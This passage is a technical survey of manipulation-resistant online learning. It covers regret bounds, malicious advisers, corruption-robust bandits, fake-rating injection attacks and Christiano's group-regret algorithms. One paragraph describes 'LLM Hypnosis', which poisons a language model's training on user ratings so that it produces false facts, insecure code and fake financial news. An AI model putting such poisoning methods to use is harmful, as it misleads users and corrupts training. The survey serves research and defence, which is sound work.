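The information that the Influence Limiter ignores from each honest rater stops growing at about 2 ln(n/c), while the worst-case bounds on total regret in this section grow at least as fast as √T. Yet the Influence Limiter's update is very similar to D-Prod's. While a rater's reputation is below 1, each rating multiplies it by 1 plus the improvement she would have made if her rating had counted in full. D-Prod multiplies an adviser's weight by 1 plus η times his improvement on the default. The Influence Limiter therefore uses a step size of 1, compared with about 0.015 for D-Prod in the example with ten advisers.

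Large steps make reputation sensitive to noise. An adviser whose results vary a lot can lose more reputation in bad rounds than he regains in good ones, even if he is slightly better than the default on average. Large steps don't weaken the damage limit, which depends on how much reputation each account starts with.

Honest raters avoid this problem under squared error. If a rater knows the true probability that the target will like an item, her improvement has mean h and variance at most h. The logarithm of her reputation grows by roughly the mean minus half the variance, which is at least about h/2, the rate that Resnick and Sami prove. A less informative rater's improvements are smaller but also less noisy, so steps of size 1 still work.

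This link between benefit and noise disappears when the loss is a count of mistakes. Suppose the default tosses a coin to answer yes or no, and an adviser is right 51% of the time. He improves on the default by 0.01 per round on average, as much as a rater who correctly says 0.6 when the forecast is 0.5. But in any one round his loss is either 0.5 below or 0.5 above the default's expected loss. With steps of size 1, his reputation would be multiplied by 1.5 or 0.5, and it would typically shrink by about an eighth per round. Even with the best step size for him, about 0.04, his reputation takes about 35,000 rounds to grow a thousandfold. In that time the learner ignores about 345 units of good advice, compared with about 14 for the rater under squared error.

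An adviser with a smaller advantage takes longer still to recognise. If his advantage is ε per round, the learner needs about 1/ε² rounds and forgoes about 1/ε units in the meantime. In a game of T rounds, the worst case is an advantage of about 1/√T, which the learner can only just detect by the end. Missing it adds about √T to the regret. A bound on total regret has to cover this case, as well as advisers who were merely lucky, whereas the Influence Limiter's logarithmic bound applies only to raters who are consistently informative.

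A steady advantage also helps a learner that aims to minimise total regret. Hu and colleagues prove that if the losses in each round are independent draws from the same distribution, and one adviser is better than all the others by Δ on average, COMPASS-Hedge's regret is of order (log N × log² T)/Δ. This bound no longer contains √T, and the algorithm doesn't need to know Δ or whether these conditions hold. But the bound still grows as the advantage shrinks. Reducing Δ from 0.2 to 0.01 makes it twenty times as large, while the Influence Limiter's bound on ignored information is the same for weak and strong raters.

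## What a regret bound does and does not promise against an attacker

A bound on total regret holds whatever the advisers say, so it gives some protection against an attacker. The amount of protection depends on what he controls. If he can only give false advice, the learner finds out each time that he was wrong, and the bound applies to him as it does to any other bad adviser. If he can falsify the feedback, the learner may never discover that his advice was bad. If his later behaviour depends on the learner's choices, the bound still holds, but it compares the learner with an alternative that was never really available.

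### Lies that the learner can check

Suppose that only one of the N advisers is honest. Under the standard bound of 2√(T ln N), a learner with one honest adviser and one liar finishes at most about 167 units behind the honest one after 10,000 rounds. With 999,999 liars, the limit rises only to 743 units, so the bound still gives good protection against many false accounts. Its protection weakens over time, because the limit for a single liar reaches 1,665 units after a million rounds and keeps growing, whereas the Influence Limiter's cap of c units stays the same however many items people rate.

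The bound also depends on a suitable learning rate. *Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System with a Malicious Expert* (Etesami, Kiyavash and colleagues, 2020) studies a learner with two advisers who answer yes or no. The honest one is right with probability μ in each round. The malicious one always knows the right answer and wants the learner to lose as much as possible. The learner uses multiplicative weights with a fixed penalty, so each mistake multiplies an adviser's weight by the same factor. The learner's loss in each round is the share of the weight on advisers who were wrong.

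Let μ be 0.8 and the penalty factor 0.5, with equal starting weights. If the malicious adviser always lies, his share of the weight falls each time the honest adviser is right, from 1/2 to 1/3, then to 1/5 and 1/9. Over the whole game, his lies add only about 1.3 units to the loss the learner would have had by following the honest adviser alone.

Etesami and colleagues prove that no sequence of lies and truths fixed in advance does much more harm than naive lying. They conclude from this that the algorithm isn't very robust. But in both cases the average loss tends to 1 − μ, or 0.2, which is also the honest adviser's own error rate, so neither strategy does any lasting harm.

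A malicious adviser who reacts to the learner can do lasting harm, because he can rebuild his weight after each lie. *Malicious Experts Versus the Multiplicative Weights Algorithm in Online Prediction* (Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang, 2020) gives a simple strategy in which he lies when his share of the weight is 1/2. Once it has dropped to 1/3, he tells the truth until the honest adviser makes a mistake, which brings his share back to 1/2.

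| Malicious adviser's share | What he does | Learner's expected loss | Proportion of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Lies | 0.2 + 0.8 × 1/2 = 0.60 | 20% |
| 1/3 | Tells the truth | 0.2 × 2/3 = 0.13 | 80% |

The learner's average loss is 0.227 instead of 0.2, or 267 extra units of loss over 10,000 rounds. The malicious adviser is wrong in a fifth of the rounds, as often as the honest one, so the learner can't identify him from his overall accuracy.

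Bayraktar and colleagues also prove that no reactive strategy can raise the average loss above 1 − μ², which is 0.36 here. For this penalty factor, the weight-counting proof from the background section gives a tighter upper bound of 2 ln 2 × 0.2, or 0.277. The 1 − μ² bound is tighter only for harsh penalties, with factors below about 0.27.

A learning rate that falls over time removes the lasting excess. With a suitable schedule, the learner's total loss after 10,000 rounds is at most about 118 units more than the honest adviser's, whatever the malicious one does, and its average loss tends to 0.2. Both results require the learner to apply its current rate to each adviser's whole record, so that old and recent mistakes count equally. Bayraktar and colleagues' formula instead multiplies the existing weights by a penalty that gets milder every round, and the theorem they cite doesn't cover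 that version.

Suppose the malicious adviser tells the truth for 6,400 rounds and then lies for 3,600. Under the printed formula, the honest adviser's early mistakes count for more than the later lies, so the learner trusts the liar almost to the end. It loses about 3,500 units, while the honest adviser loses about 2,000. A learner that applies its current rate to the whole record stops trusting the liar after about 1,600 lies and also loses about 2,000.

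These attacks need an adviser who knows the outcome. Etesami and colleagues show that an adviser who knows nothing about it can do no better than toss a coin.

Advisers who mean no harm may also distort their forecasts to gain influence. *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning* (Mortazavi, Lin and Mehta, 2024) discusses advisers who each want the largest possible share of the weight in the next round. Under multiplicative weights, honesty isn't their best policy even with squared error, because an adviser's share also depends on the total weight, which changes with the outcome. An earlier algorithm by Freeman and co-authors solves this by comparing each adviser's loss with the weighted average, which keeps the total constant. Its regret is of order √T under full information but T^(2/3) under bandit feedback. Mortazavi and colleagues prove that the bandit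 version can't improve on T^(2/3), though another truthful algorithm might.

### Why a good bandit learner is cheap to steer

An attacker can mislead a learner by falsifying feedback, without giving any advice. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) gives the example of click fraud. A bot makes searches that bring up a competitor's advertisement and never clicks on it. This makes the advertisement look unpopular, so the website shows another one. The website's regret may be low when measured on the recorded clicks, but those clicks no longer reflect what real customers want.

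Bandit learners are especially easy to fool because they rarely try options that look bad. Most papers on the subject use rewards instead of losses, so higher is better. Suppose option A has an average reward of 0.5 and option B has 0.4. A learner whose regret over 10,000 rounds is 100 chooses B about 1,000 times, because each choice of B adds 0.1 to its regret.

Suppose B's average reward is really 0.6, but an attacker subtracts 0.2 from the reported reward whenever the learner chooses B. The learner receives the same data as before, so it again chooses B only about 1,000 times. It now misses out on an average reward of 0.1 in each of the other 9,000 rounds.

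| Regret without an attack | Times the learner chooses B | Total falsification | Regret under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3,000 | 600 | 700 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 200 | 900 |
| 20 | 200 | 40 | 980 |

The better the learner does without an attack, the less falsification an attacker needs to mislead it. Under full information, the learner would see B's reward in every round, and the attacker would need at least 1,000 units of falsification just to make the two options look equal.

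*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) presents attacks on two popular algorithms. The first, ε-greedy, usually chooses the option with the best average reward so far, but picks at random in a small and shrinking fraction of rounds. The second, UCB (for "upper confidence bound"), adds a margin to each option's average, with a larger margin for options it has tried less often, and chooses the option with the highest total.

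The attacker doesn't know the true averages, but he sees each reward as it arrives. Whenever the learner tries an option other than his target, he lowers the reported reward just enough to keep that option's average safely below the target's. Raising the target's reward instead would require far more total change to the rewards, because a successful attack makes the learner choose the target in almost every round.

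The total falsification grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. In one simulation, the target's average reward was 0.1 below that of the other option. ε-greedy chose the target in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds under attack and in 6 without an attack. In another simulation, UCB chose the target in all but two of ten million rounds under attack and in only 156 without an attack.

Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*, reduced the total falsification needed to attack UCB to order √(log T). *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) shows that algorithms designed for arbitrary rewards are vulnerable too. An attacker can steer any no-regret bandit learner to his target in nearly all rounds, using total falsification that grows more slowly than T. The paper leaves open how to defend against an attacker with this aim.

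### Attacks that only add fake ratings

Few real attackers can rewrite genuine feedback, and a website would notice a rating of minus 300. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who can only add fake ratings within the normal range. This attacker can rate any item at any time, including items the learner didn't choose.

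One test of this attack used ten films from MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, with the least popular film as the target. The attacker waits until UCB has tried another film 346 times, then adds enough of the lowest possible ratings to push its average well below the target's. The fake ratings also reduce UCB's uncertainty about the film. UCB's uncertainty margins grow so slowly that it then does not return to the film for about a million rounds.

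After a million ratings, genuine and fake, UCB was choosing the target 99.68% of the time. When the same number of fake ratings were added at random times, it chose the target only 0.02% of the time. A second version of the attack, which added at most ten fake ratings at a time and then paused, was just as successful, so an unusual burst of bad ratings is not a reliable warning sign.

The experiment used a learner with no defences, and its model leaves out user accounts and the filtering that real websites do. Zeng and colleagues also point out that when people rate films the website didn't recommend, their ratings dilute the fake ones. If such ratings arrive steadily, the attacker may have to keep adding fakes for as long as the system runs.

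Language models are open to a similar attack when companies train them on users' ratings. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who can only write prompts and rate the answers. The attacker asks the model to choose at random between a false statement and a harmless one, then upvotes the false one or downvotes the harmless one. After training on these ratings, the model becomes more likely to produce the false statement, even in reply to ordinary prompts. Hilel and colleagues used this method to insert invented facts, insecure code and fake financial news. The bandit theorems don't apply directly, because this attacker also influences which answers the model gives him to rate.

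### How regret grows with the amount of falsification

A learner can defend itself if the attacker's resources are limited. Lykouris and colleagues measure the attack by its total corruption, C, which is the largest change the attacker makes to any option's reward in each round, summed over all rounds. The attacker may know the learner's probabilities but must change the rewards before the learner draws an option.

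Under this condition, the attacker no longer knows when the learner will choose option B, so he has to falsify B's reward in all 10,000 rounds. The earlier attack on B therefore takes 2,000 units instead of 200.

Standard algorithms can still fail after very little corruption. Some try every option for a while and permanently drop any that looks clearly worse than another. An attacker can get the best option dropped by falsifying on the order of log T early rewards.

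Lykouris and colleagues' solution is to run several copies of such an algorithm at once. In each round, the learner picks one copy at random and gives the result only to that copy. A copy picked one time in a hundred receives about 1% of the corruption on average. It learns slowly, but corruption is less likely to mislead it. When it rules out an option, the faster copies must drop that option too. The learner doesn't need to know C in advance.

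The regret of this method grows in proportion to C, but the multiplier is large. With ten options, a gap of 0.1 between the best and each of the others, and 10,000 rounds, the bound exceeds 10,000 even if C is 1. The guarantee therefore becomes useful only in much longer games. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019) improved on this. According to *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026), the 2019 paper established the form that later work treats as standard, in which C is added to the ordinary regret.

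In *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice* (2020), Amir, Attias and colleagues proved a bound of this kind for full information. They assume that the true losses in each round are independent draws from a fixed distribution, and that the best adviser beats every other by at least Δ on average. If the learner knows Δ, its expected regret is at most (4 ln N)/Δ + 4C. With ten advisers, a Δ of 0.2 and 50 units of corruption, the limit is 246 units, however long the game lasts. A learner with a falling learning rate achieves a bound of the same order without knowing Δ or C.

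The learner must again apply the falling rate to each adviser's whole record. If it instead multiplies its existing weights by milder and milder penalties, early falsifications keep too much influence. Amir and colleagues show that its regret can then be of order C/Δ, or ten times C when Δ is 0.1.

No algorithm can avoid a loss of order C. Suppose one of two advisers is always right and the other always wrong, but for the first C rounds the attacker reports a loss of zero for both. The learner can only guess which adviser is right, so it loses about C/2 units before it receives any useful feedback.

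That calculation counts true losses. If the reported losses were the real ones, the learner would lose nothing by guessing in those rounds. Ito (2021), in *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems*, proves that regret on reported losses grows only with the square root of C:

| Work | Feedback | Order of the regret bound | Losses or rewards it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
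| Lykouris and colleagues | Bandit | Proportional to C, with a large multiplier | Reported |
| Amir and colleagues | Full information | (ln N)/Δ + C | True |
| Ito | Full information | (ln N)/Δ + √(C × (ln N)/Δ) | Reported |

With ten advisers, a Δ of 0.2 and 1,000 units of corruption, Amir and colleagues' bound is 1,012 and Ito's is 119, ignoring constants. The bounds don't conflict, because the first is for regret on true losses and the second for regret on reported losses, and these can differ by up to 2C. Ito recommends counting reported losses when someone has tampered with the advisers' predictions, since the learner then suffers the altered losses. True losses are the right measure when the attacker changes only what the learner sees, as with fake restaurant reviews, which don't change how much a customer enjoys her meal.

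The Influence Limiter also relies on true feedback. An attacker who takes over the target's account can confirm his own false ratings and earn reputation from them.

### Attackers who see the choice first

The attacks on ε-greedy and UCB used a stronger attacker, who sees which option the learner has chosen before deciding what to falsify. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) describes how such an attacker can do more damage with a small budget by acting only when the learner picks an option it rarely tries. Bandit algorithms often divide an observed loss by the probability of the choice, so an error the attacker adds to the loss of an option with a 1% probability is multiplied by 100.

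A learner that knows the budget C can allow for this kind of attack. After it has tried an option k times, the attacker can have shifted that option's average by at most C/k, so the learner adds C/k to its margin of error. If C is 200, it needs more than 2,000 tries of an option to rule out a shift of 0.1. The wider margin wastes many tries if there is no attacker, but it prevents the learner from abandoning a good option too early.

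If the learner doesn't know C, it can't have the best guarantee for every level of corruption. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026) makes this point for bandits whose rewards depend on measurable features of the options. In the example with options A and B, a learner whose regret is 100 when nobody attacks has a regret of 900 when someone falsifies 200 units, because it can't distinguish the two situations. To do better under attack, it must try B more often, which raises its regret when there is no attack.

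Low regret in ordinary conditions is therefore a poor sign of security. An operator must decide beforehand how much falsification, C, to prepare for, much as the designer of an Influence Limiter must choose n. Overestimating C only adds to the regret, but if the estimate is too low, the guarantee no longer holds.

### When the learner's choices change the advice

The standard regret bound uses the advisers' losses as they occurred and doesn't account for what would have happened if the learner had behaved differently.

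Suppose an adviser does his research only if the learner followed him in the previous round. He loses 0.1 in a round when he does it and 0.6 otherwise. The default always loses 0.4. A learner that uses the default for 1,000 rounds loses 400. The adviser loses 600 because the learner never followed him, so the learner has no regret. Yet if it had followed him from the start, it would have lost 0.6 in the first round and 0.1 in every later one, or about 100.

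Raman Arora, Ofer Dekel and Ambuj Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, proposed a measure that includes this missed opportunity:

policy regret = (learner's loss) − (smallest loss it could have had by making the same choice in every round, with the adversary reacting to that choice)

In the example, the policy regret is about 300.

No learner can guarantee low policy regret against every adversary. Suppose there are two options, and the adversary knows which one the learner is more likely to choose first. If the learner starts with that option, both options lose 1 in every round from then on. Otherwise, neither loses anything. The learner has at least a 50% chance of starting with the more likely option, so its expected policy regret over T rounds is about T/2 or more. Its ordinary regret is always zero, because the two options have the same loss in every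 round.

The adversary in this proof never forgets the first round. If he reacts only to the last few rounds, the learner can keep policy regret to order T^(2/3) by repeating each choice many times in a row. In the earlier example, a learner that tries the adviser for one round at a time loses 0.6 each time. If it follows him for ten consecutive rounds, it loses 1.5 in total, compared with 4 for the default, and finds that he improves when it follows him.

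A bound on regret to the default has the same limitation. If one of the two options in the trap is the default, a learner that falls into the trap loses a unit in every round but does no worse than the default. Neither kind of regret measures the benefit of deterring attacks, although Resnick and Sami's case for a damage limit rests partly on that benefit.

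## Whose loss counts: regret of the honest users alone

A website that recommends things to many people usually relies on them to report how well its recommendations turned out. It uses these reports both to measure its success and to decide what to recommend to everyone else. Paul Christiano's doctoral dissertation, *Manipulation-resistant Online Learning* (2017), gives the example of an online marketplace that learns to recommend merchants with good reviews. A bad merchant pays for favourable reviews, and the marketplace starts to recommend him. By its own measure the marketplace is doing well, although its honest customers are worse off.

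Suppose 100 honest customers and 300 paid reviewers each make one purchase. An honest customer loses 0.2 with the good merchant and 0.8 with the bad one. The paid reviewers report a loss of 1 for the good merchant and 0 for the bad one.

| | If everyone uses the good merchant | If everyone uses the bad merchant |
|---|---|---|
| Honest customers' loss | 20 | 80 |
| Loss the paid reviewers report | 300 | 0 |
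| Total | 320 | 80 |

The bad merchant is the best choice by the total, so a learner that recommends him to everybody has zero total regret, even though the honest customers have lost 60 units more than they needed to. Most of the feedback is false, so a defence that assumes only a little of it is false would not help. But the marketplace knows which account sent each report, and Christiano's algorithms use this information.

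### A guarantee for every possible group

Christiano measures regret separately for each group of users, H:

regret of H = (H's loss on its own decisions) − (smallest loss H could have had if all its members had followed the same adviser)

An adviser here can be any rule for choosing a merchant. The manipulators are other users, who lie about their losses. In the example, the regret of the honest customers is 80 − 20, or 60.

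The learner doesn't know which users are honest, so Christiano asks for low regret for every possible group of users at once. The honest users are one of these groups, so the theorem applies to them without a definition of honesty. A ring of paid reviewers is another group, and it gets the same kind of guarantee, measured by the losses its members report.

This is a regret objective, because a learner that ignores good advice does worse than the best adviser for H. It is also a damage limit. If the learner could identify the members of H, it could discard all other reports and would have only the ordinary regret of learning from H's data. Any regret beyond that comes from being unable to identify them, so a bound on this extra regret limits the damage manipulators can do. The designer can't choose this limit, though he can choose c in the Influence Limiter.

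### Advisers that sit out some decisions

One way to meet the objective is to make a separate copy of each adviser for every possible group of users and let each copy advise only its own group. Researchers call advisers that sometimes stay silent "sleeping experts" or specialists, and Hedge needs only a small change to handle them. The regret bound depends on the logarithm of the number of advisers, so even a huge number of copies would be tolerable in theory. But 100 users form about 10³⁰ groups, far too many for a computer to track.

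Christiano (2016), in *Collaborative Prediction with Expert Advice*, avoids the copies by learning when each adviser should sit out. For every pair of an adviser and a user, the learner keeps a number z between 0 and 1, which sets how far that adviser takes part in that user's decisions. When a user has to decide, the learner does four things:

1. It multiplies each adviser's weight by the adviser's z for this user, and follows the advisers in proportion to the results.
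2. It receives the user's report of what each adviser's choice would have cost.
3. It updates each adviser's weight, counting the adviser's own loss for the fraction z and the learner's loss for the rest. If z is 0, the report therefore has no effect on the adviser's standing.
4. It raises z if the adviser did better than the learner for this user, and lowers z if the adviser did worse.

If a paid reviewer keeps reporting high losses for a good adviser, that adviser's z for the reviewer falls towards zero, and the lies stop hurting the adviser. The reviewer can still raise a bad adviser's weight, but honest customers report high losses for that adviser, so its z for them falls and the learner stops following it on their behalf.

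The proof combines two ordinary regret bounds. An adviser's lead is the learner's loss minus the adviser's loss. Under Hedge, no adviser's lead, weighted by how far the adviser takes part, adds up to more than order √(T ln N) over T decisions with N advisers. The learner chooses each z with a two-option version of Hedge, whose options are "take part" and "sit out". For each user, this does nearly as well as the better option. An adviser's weighted lead is therefore at least its lead on H's decisions alone, minus an error of order √(T × number of users).

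Together, the two bounds show that any adviser's lead on H's decisions is at most the sum of the two errors. The best adviser's lead is H's regret. The group H appears only in the proof, so the result holds for every group.

The dissertation improves this by starting every z at 1, so that every adviser at first takes part for everyone. The learner then has to find out only which users to exclude. With m users outside H, the bound becomes

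regret of H ≤ order √(T × (m + ln N))

### What manipulators can cost

If each user makes k decisions and a share α of the users are manipulators, the extra regret is of order √(kα) per user. With k = 100 and α = 1%, that is about 1 unit, or 0.01 per decision. Here is how it compares with the alternatives for 10,000 users, 100 of them manipulators, and 1,000 advisers, ignoring constants:

| How the honest users learn | Limit on regret per honest user after 100 decisions |
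|---|---|
| Each alone | 26 units |
| Together, using Christiano's algorithm | 1.0 |
| Together, if the learner knew who was honest | 0.26 |

Pooling therefore provides most of the possible benefit even though the learner can't identify the liars. The limit on extra regret per decision also shrinks as users make more decisions. After 10,000 decisions each, the extra regret is about 10 units per user, or 0.001 per decision.

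The group's total extra regret is of order √(T × m), so it doubles when the number of manipulators quadruples. In this example it is 10,000 units, or 100 for each manipulator. Christiano suggests charging every user an entry fee and redistributing the money so that new manipulators do no net harm. Here, covering the theoretical limit would take a fee of 100 units, which is a large fee for an honest customer who will make only 100 purchases.

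The count T includes the manipulators' own decisions, so they can raise the limit by being very active. If each of the 100 manipulators made 100,000 decisions instead of 100, the limit per honest user would rise from about 1.0 to 3.5. Another version of the algorithm counts only H's decisions, so its limit in this example is 2.4 however active the manipulators are.

The dissertation says that neither the Influence Limiter nor DSybil gives a meaningful statistical guarantee in this setting. Both learn whom to trust separately for each person, and someone who makes 100 purchases can't test thousands of strangers. Christiano's algorithm lets honest users share what they learn about the advisers. But √(kα) grows with the number of decisions, unlike the Influence Limiter's cap. The dissertation contains proofs but no experiments, so it is unknown how close real attacks would come to these limits.

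### Using a social network

So far, the learner treats every account separately. A website that knows who is friends with whom can also use those friendships, because honest people probably have few manipulators among their friends. Christiano's second algorithm replaces the share of manipulators among all users with the share of honest users' friendships that are with manipulators. An attacker can open many accounts, but each friendship with an honest user requires that user to accept him.

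The learner now has to consider whole groups again, since a user's friends affect how far it should trust her. Christiano replaces the list of all groups with a matrix that describes users in pairs. Its entries stand in for probabilities, such as the probability that two users are both honest. Checking whether the matrix matches a real set of probabilities over groups is too hard in general, so he requires only that it satisfy some simple consistency rules and be positive semidefinite. This is an algebraic condition that every real set of probabilities meets and that a computer can check quickly.

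This is called a relaxation because it admits some matrices that match no real probabilities. It still includes every true grouping, so doing nearly as well as the best matrix means doing nearly as well as the best group. The learner starts by favouring matrices that put friends on the same side, and adjusts this preference as reports come in. For 10,000 users, it handles hundreds of millions of entries instead of 2^10,000 groups, which is possible but slow if repeated for every decision.

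The network matters most when k = 1 and nobody has a track record. Suppose half of the 10,000 accounts are false. The plain algorithm's limit is then 1.4 units per honest user. That guarantee is almost worthless, because Christiano's losses run from −1 to 1, so a user could lose at most 2 by a single bad choice. If only 0.1% of honest users' ties lead to false accounts, √(kα) with the new α is about 0.03.

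The full theorem gives a looser limit because it adds (ln d)/d to the share of bad ties, where d is the number of ties per user. With 200 ties per user, the limit is about 0.33 units per honest user, still less than a quarter of the plain limit. But if only 1% of the accounts are false, the plain limit is 0.10 and the network limit is at least 0.16, so using the network makes the guarantee worse. Christiano shows that some term of this kind is unavoidable. If users form separate circles of friends and only one person in each circle ever makes a decision, knowing the circles doesn't help the learner.

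Other defences based on social networks also depend on honest accounts having few ties to false ones, as Prost (2026) notes in a survey of earlier work in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*. Christiano's bound weakens gradually as these ties become more common. If 10% of honest users' ties led to false accounts, the limit of 0.33 would rise to about 0.55.

### A minority with unusual tastes

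A learner that minimises total regret can neglect honest people too. If 9,900 customers prefer one merchant and 100 prefer another, recommending the first to everybody may give the lowest total loss, and the minority's losses barely affect the total. But the minority is also a group H, so Christiano's guarantee covers it. When the guarantee is applied to the minority, the other 9,900 users are in the same position as manipulators, although they are telling the truth.

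The guarantee is weaker for a small group. The 2016 paper gives a regret bound of about √(k × ln(1/share)) per member, as long as the group is large enough to share the losses made while finding a good adviser. For 100 people among 10,000, this is about 22 units after 100 decisions, compared with 26 if each learned alone. For a group of 1,000, it is about 15. Pooling helps a small minority more when there are many advisers. With a million advisers, each member's regret would be 37 units if they learned alone, while the bound with pooling would still be about 22.

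Christiano shows that this regret is close to the minimum when the users fall into equal groups with unrelated tastes. Even given everyone else's grouping, the learner would have to find out which of 100 groups a newcomer belonged to, which is the same problem as choosing among 100 advisers.

The bound also omits a term of order √(T ln ln T) for the whole group. In this example the term is about 1,600 units, or 16 for each member of a group of 100. In a group of ten it would be 160 each, far more than each member would risk by learning alone. The guarantee for every group is therefore useful to a sizeable minority but not to a handful of people.

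### When each user sees only her own result

The guarantees above need full information, but a customer in a real marketplace knows only about the merchant she used. The dissertation extends the algorithm to bandit feedback, but the bound then grows with the number of options. With 100 merchants, the bound becomes meaningful only after each user has made roughly 100 decisions, by which time she could have tried every merchant herself.

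Christiano proves that no algorithm can avoid this in the worst case. Suppose each customer has an even chance of liking each merchant, independently of everyone else, and makes 50 purchases. There is at least one merchant whom half or more of the customers never try, and about half of those customers would have liked him. Let H be the customers who never tried him but would have liked him. They could have lost nothing by always buying from him, but they lost about half a unit per purchase, even though nobody lied. H exists as a group only by coincidence, but a guarantee for every group has to cover it.

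Awerbuch and Kleinberg, in *Competitive Collaborative Learning*, had earlier achieved much faster learning by ruling out such coincidences. They assume that a constant fraction of the users are honest and that these users fall into coalitions whose members would all get the same expected quality from a given product at a given time. Their algorithm reduces the average regret per honest user to a small constant in a time that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the problem's size. Quality may change over time, as with an eBay seller who delivers perfectly for a while and then withholds goods. But Christiano points out that the assumption about coalitions is likely to fail if the sellers are hostile. For example, a seller could serve known reviewers well and cheat everyone else.

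*Robust Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* (Vial, Shakkottai and Srikant, 2020) makes a similar assumption. It studies agents that all face the same options with the same average rewards. Each agent tries a few options and occasionally asks another agent for a recommendation. Under an earlier method, a single malicious agent that recommends options at random is enough to cancel the benefit of working together, however many honest agents there are, because over time it gets every honest agent to test every bad option.

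Their remedy is to block agents who give bad recommendations, for longer and longer periods. A bad recommendation at time t leads to a block until about time t². For example, one at time 10 leads to a block until about time 100, and another at time 100 leads to a block until about time 10,000. Honest agents make most of their mistakes early, when blocks are short, so they soon return and can help spread the best option.

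With K options, n honest agents and m malicious ones, each honest agent's regret grows in proportion to m + K/n, compared with K for an agent working alone. For 100 options, 50 honest agents and 10 malicious ones, these factors are 12 and 100. If there are as many malicious agents as options, the guarantee is no better than for working alone. The bound applies to each honest agent separately, whereas Christiano's covers a group's total, so one member could still have a large loss. But the per-agent bound doesn't allow for differences in taste. An honest agent with unusual preferences would look malicious to the others, and they would block her.

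### Deciding whom to deal with

Following one adviser is often too crude, because a customer may want to know which of hundreds of merchants are trustworthy. In *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, Christiano (2014) considers users who meet in pairs and decide each time whether to interact. His benchmark is what the honest users would have gained if they had always dealt with one another and never with anyone else.

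In his main example, one user can do another a favour but loses 1 by doing so. Suppose the favour is worth 2 to the recipient three times out of four and nothing otherwise, so its average value is 1.5. If the recipient reports no benefit, nobody else can tell whether the favour failed by chance, the giver never did it, or the recipient is lying.

The protocol gives every pair of users a probability of interacting, which starts at 1. After each encounter, a learner proposes adjustments that would bring some groups of users together and separate others. Because the protocol learns adjustments rather than the interactions themselves, it can guarantee that no group H would have done much better by dealing only with its own members. Using a learner to choose the interactions directly would protect only the total payoff of all users, including the manipulators.

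The regret is of order k^(2/3) per user for k interactions each, and Christiano proves that it can't be lower than order √k. If half the users are honest in the favour example, and we ignore constants, the bound guarantees them a gain only after about 4,100 interactions each, whereas a bound of order √k would guarantee one after about 260. The later version, *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (Christiano, 2016), stresses that the protocol works even when most users are malicious and that users with different tastes do little damage to one another.

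All these guarantees assume that the honest users keep telling the truth. In the favour example, a user who understates her benefits gains in the short run, although others will gradually stop dealing with her. Christiano shows that, in general, no protocol can meet his guarantee and also make honesty everyone's best strategy. Similarly, *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (2023) shows that competing firms that train a model together often have an incentive to distort their contributions so heavily that collaboration becomes useless.

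Prost addresses the incentive to manipulate by limiting what a manipulator can gain. He scores each author in a scientific publishing network on several signals and uses the lowest score as the author's reputation, so inflating one signal achieves little. In his model, the gain from manipulation is at most the gap between the author's strongest and weakest honest signals, unless some mix of tricks raises every signal by more than it costs. In simulations on synthetic data, fake identities and collusion rings lost rank once they went beyond small-scale manipulation, but the ranking also reflected honest accounts' quality less accurately. A limit on the manipulator's gain doesn't limit the harm to honest users, since someone who wants to cause harm may not care about his own rank.

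## When to put damage first and when to minimise total regret

Resnick and Sami rank limiting damage above using good advice because "when damage is limited, attackers will have no incentive to attack". If so, a limit would both cap the damage from each attack and reduce the number of attacks. The case for minimising total regret starts from the worry that ignoring a true warning can hurt as much as believing a false one.

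### Does a damage limit keep attackers away?

The incentive argument has four premises:

1. Attackers want to profit.
2. An attacker's profit depends on how much damage he does, so a cap on damage also caps his profit.
3. An attack costs something, if only the effort of opening accounts.
4. The designer can set the cap low enough that the profit doesn't cover the cost.

If all four hold, the designer's choice of c affects how many people attack. That changes the earlier calculation for 50 honest raters with n at 1,000, where the worst-case total of damage and ignored information was lowest at c = 100. The calculation assumed a single attacker, but the limit applies to each attacker separately:

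| Number of attackers | Worst-case total if c = 1 | Worst-case total if c = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 691 | 230 |
| 1 | 692 | 330 |
| 5 | 696 | 730 |
| 20 | 711 | 2,230 |

The strict limit is better if the generous one would attract five or more attackers. With fewer, the loss from wasting good advice under the strict limit outweighs the damage it prevents.

The weakest premise is that profit depends on damage, because the two can differ widely. Suppose a false recommendation that does one unit of damage earns a publisher $2, each new account costs him $1, and the website has 10,000 targets, with n set at 1,000 and c at 1. The limit protects each target separately, so he can use the same 1,000 accounts against all of them. The accounts cost him $1,000 and can do one unit of damage to every target, which earns him up to $20,000. Each reader loses so little, spread over many books, that she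 may never notice.

A designer can respond by giving newcomers even less influence. An account can do at most c/n units of net damage to each target, so it is worth at most $2 × 10,000 × c/n to an attacker. Lowering c/n from 0.001 to 0.00005 reduces that to $1, the price of an account. An honest rater who is right 90% of the time then waits about 89 ratings for full influence instead of 62. This wait grows only logarithmically as the damage limit tightens, so deterrence delays honest raters fairly little, but the designer has to know roughly what a unit of damage is worth to an attacker. She could also treat all users who get the same recommendations as one target, with one limit for the whole group. Resnick and Sami list safe ways of combining information from several targets as a problem for future research.

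Even a very low limit doesn't cap the profit of an attacker who is willing to help first, because the limit applies to net damage. If he does a reader 5 units of good and then 5 units of damage, she ends up no worse off, but he has earned $10 from her.

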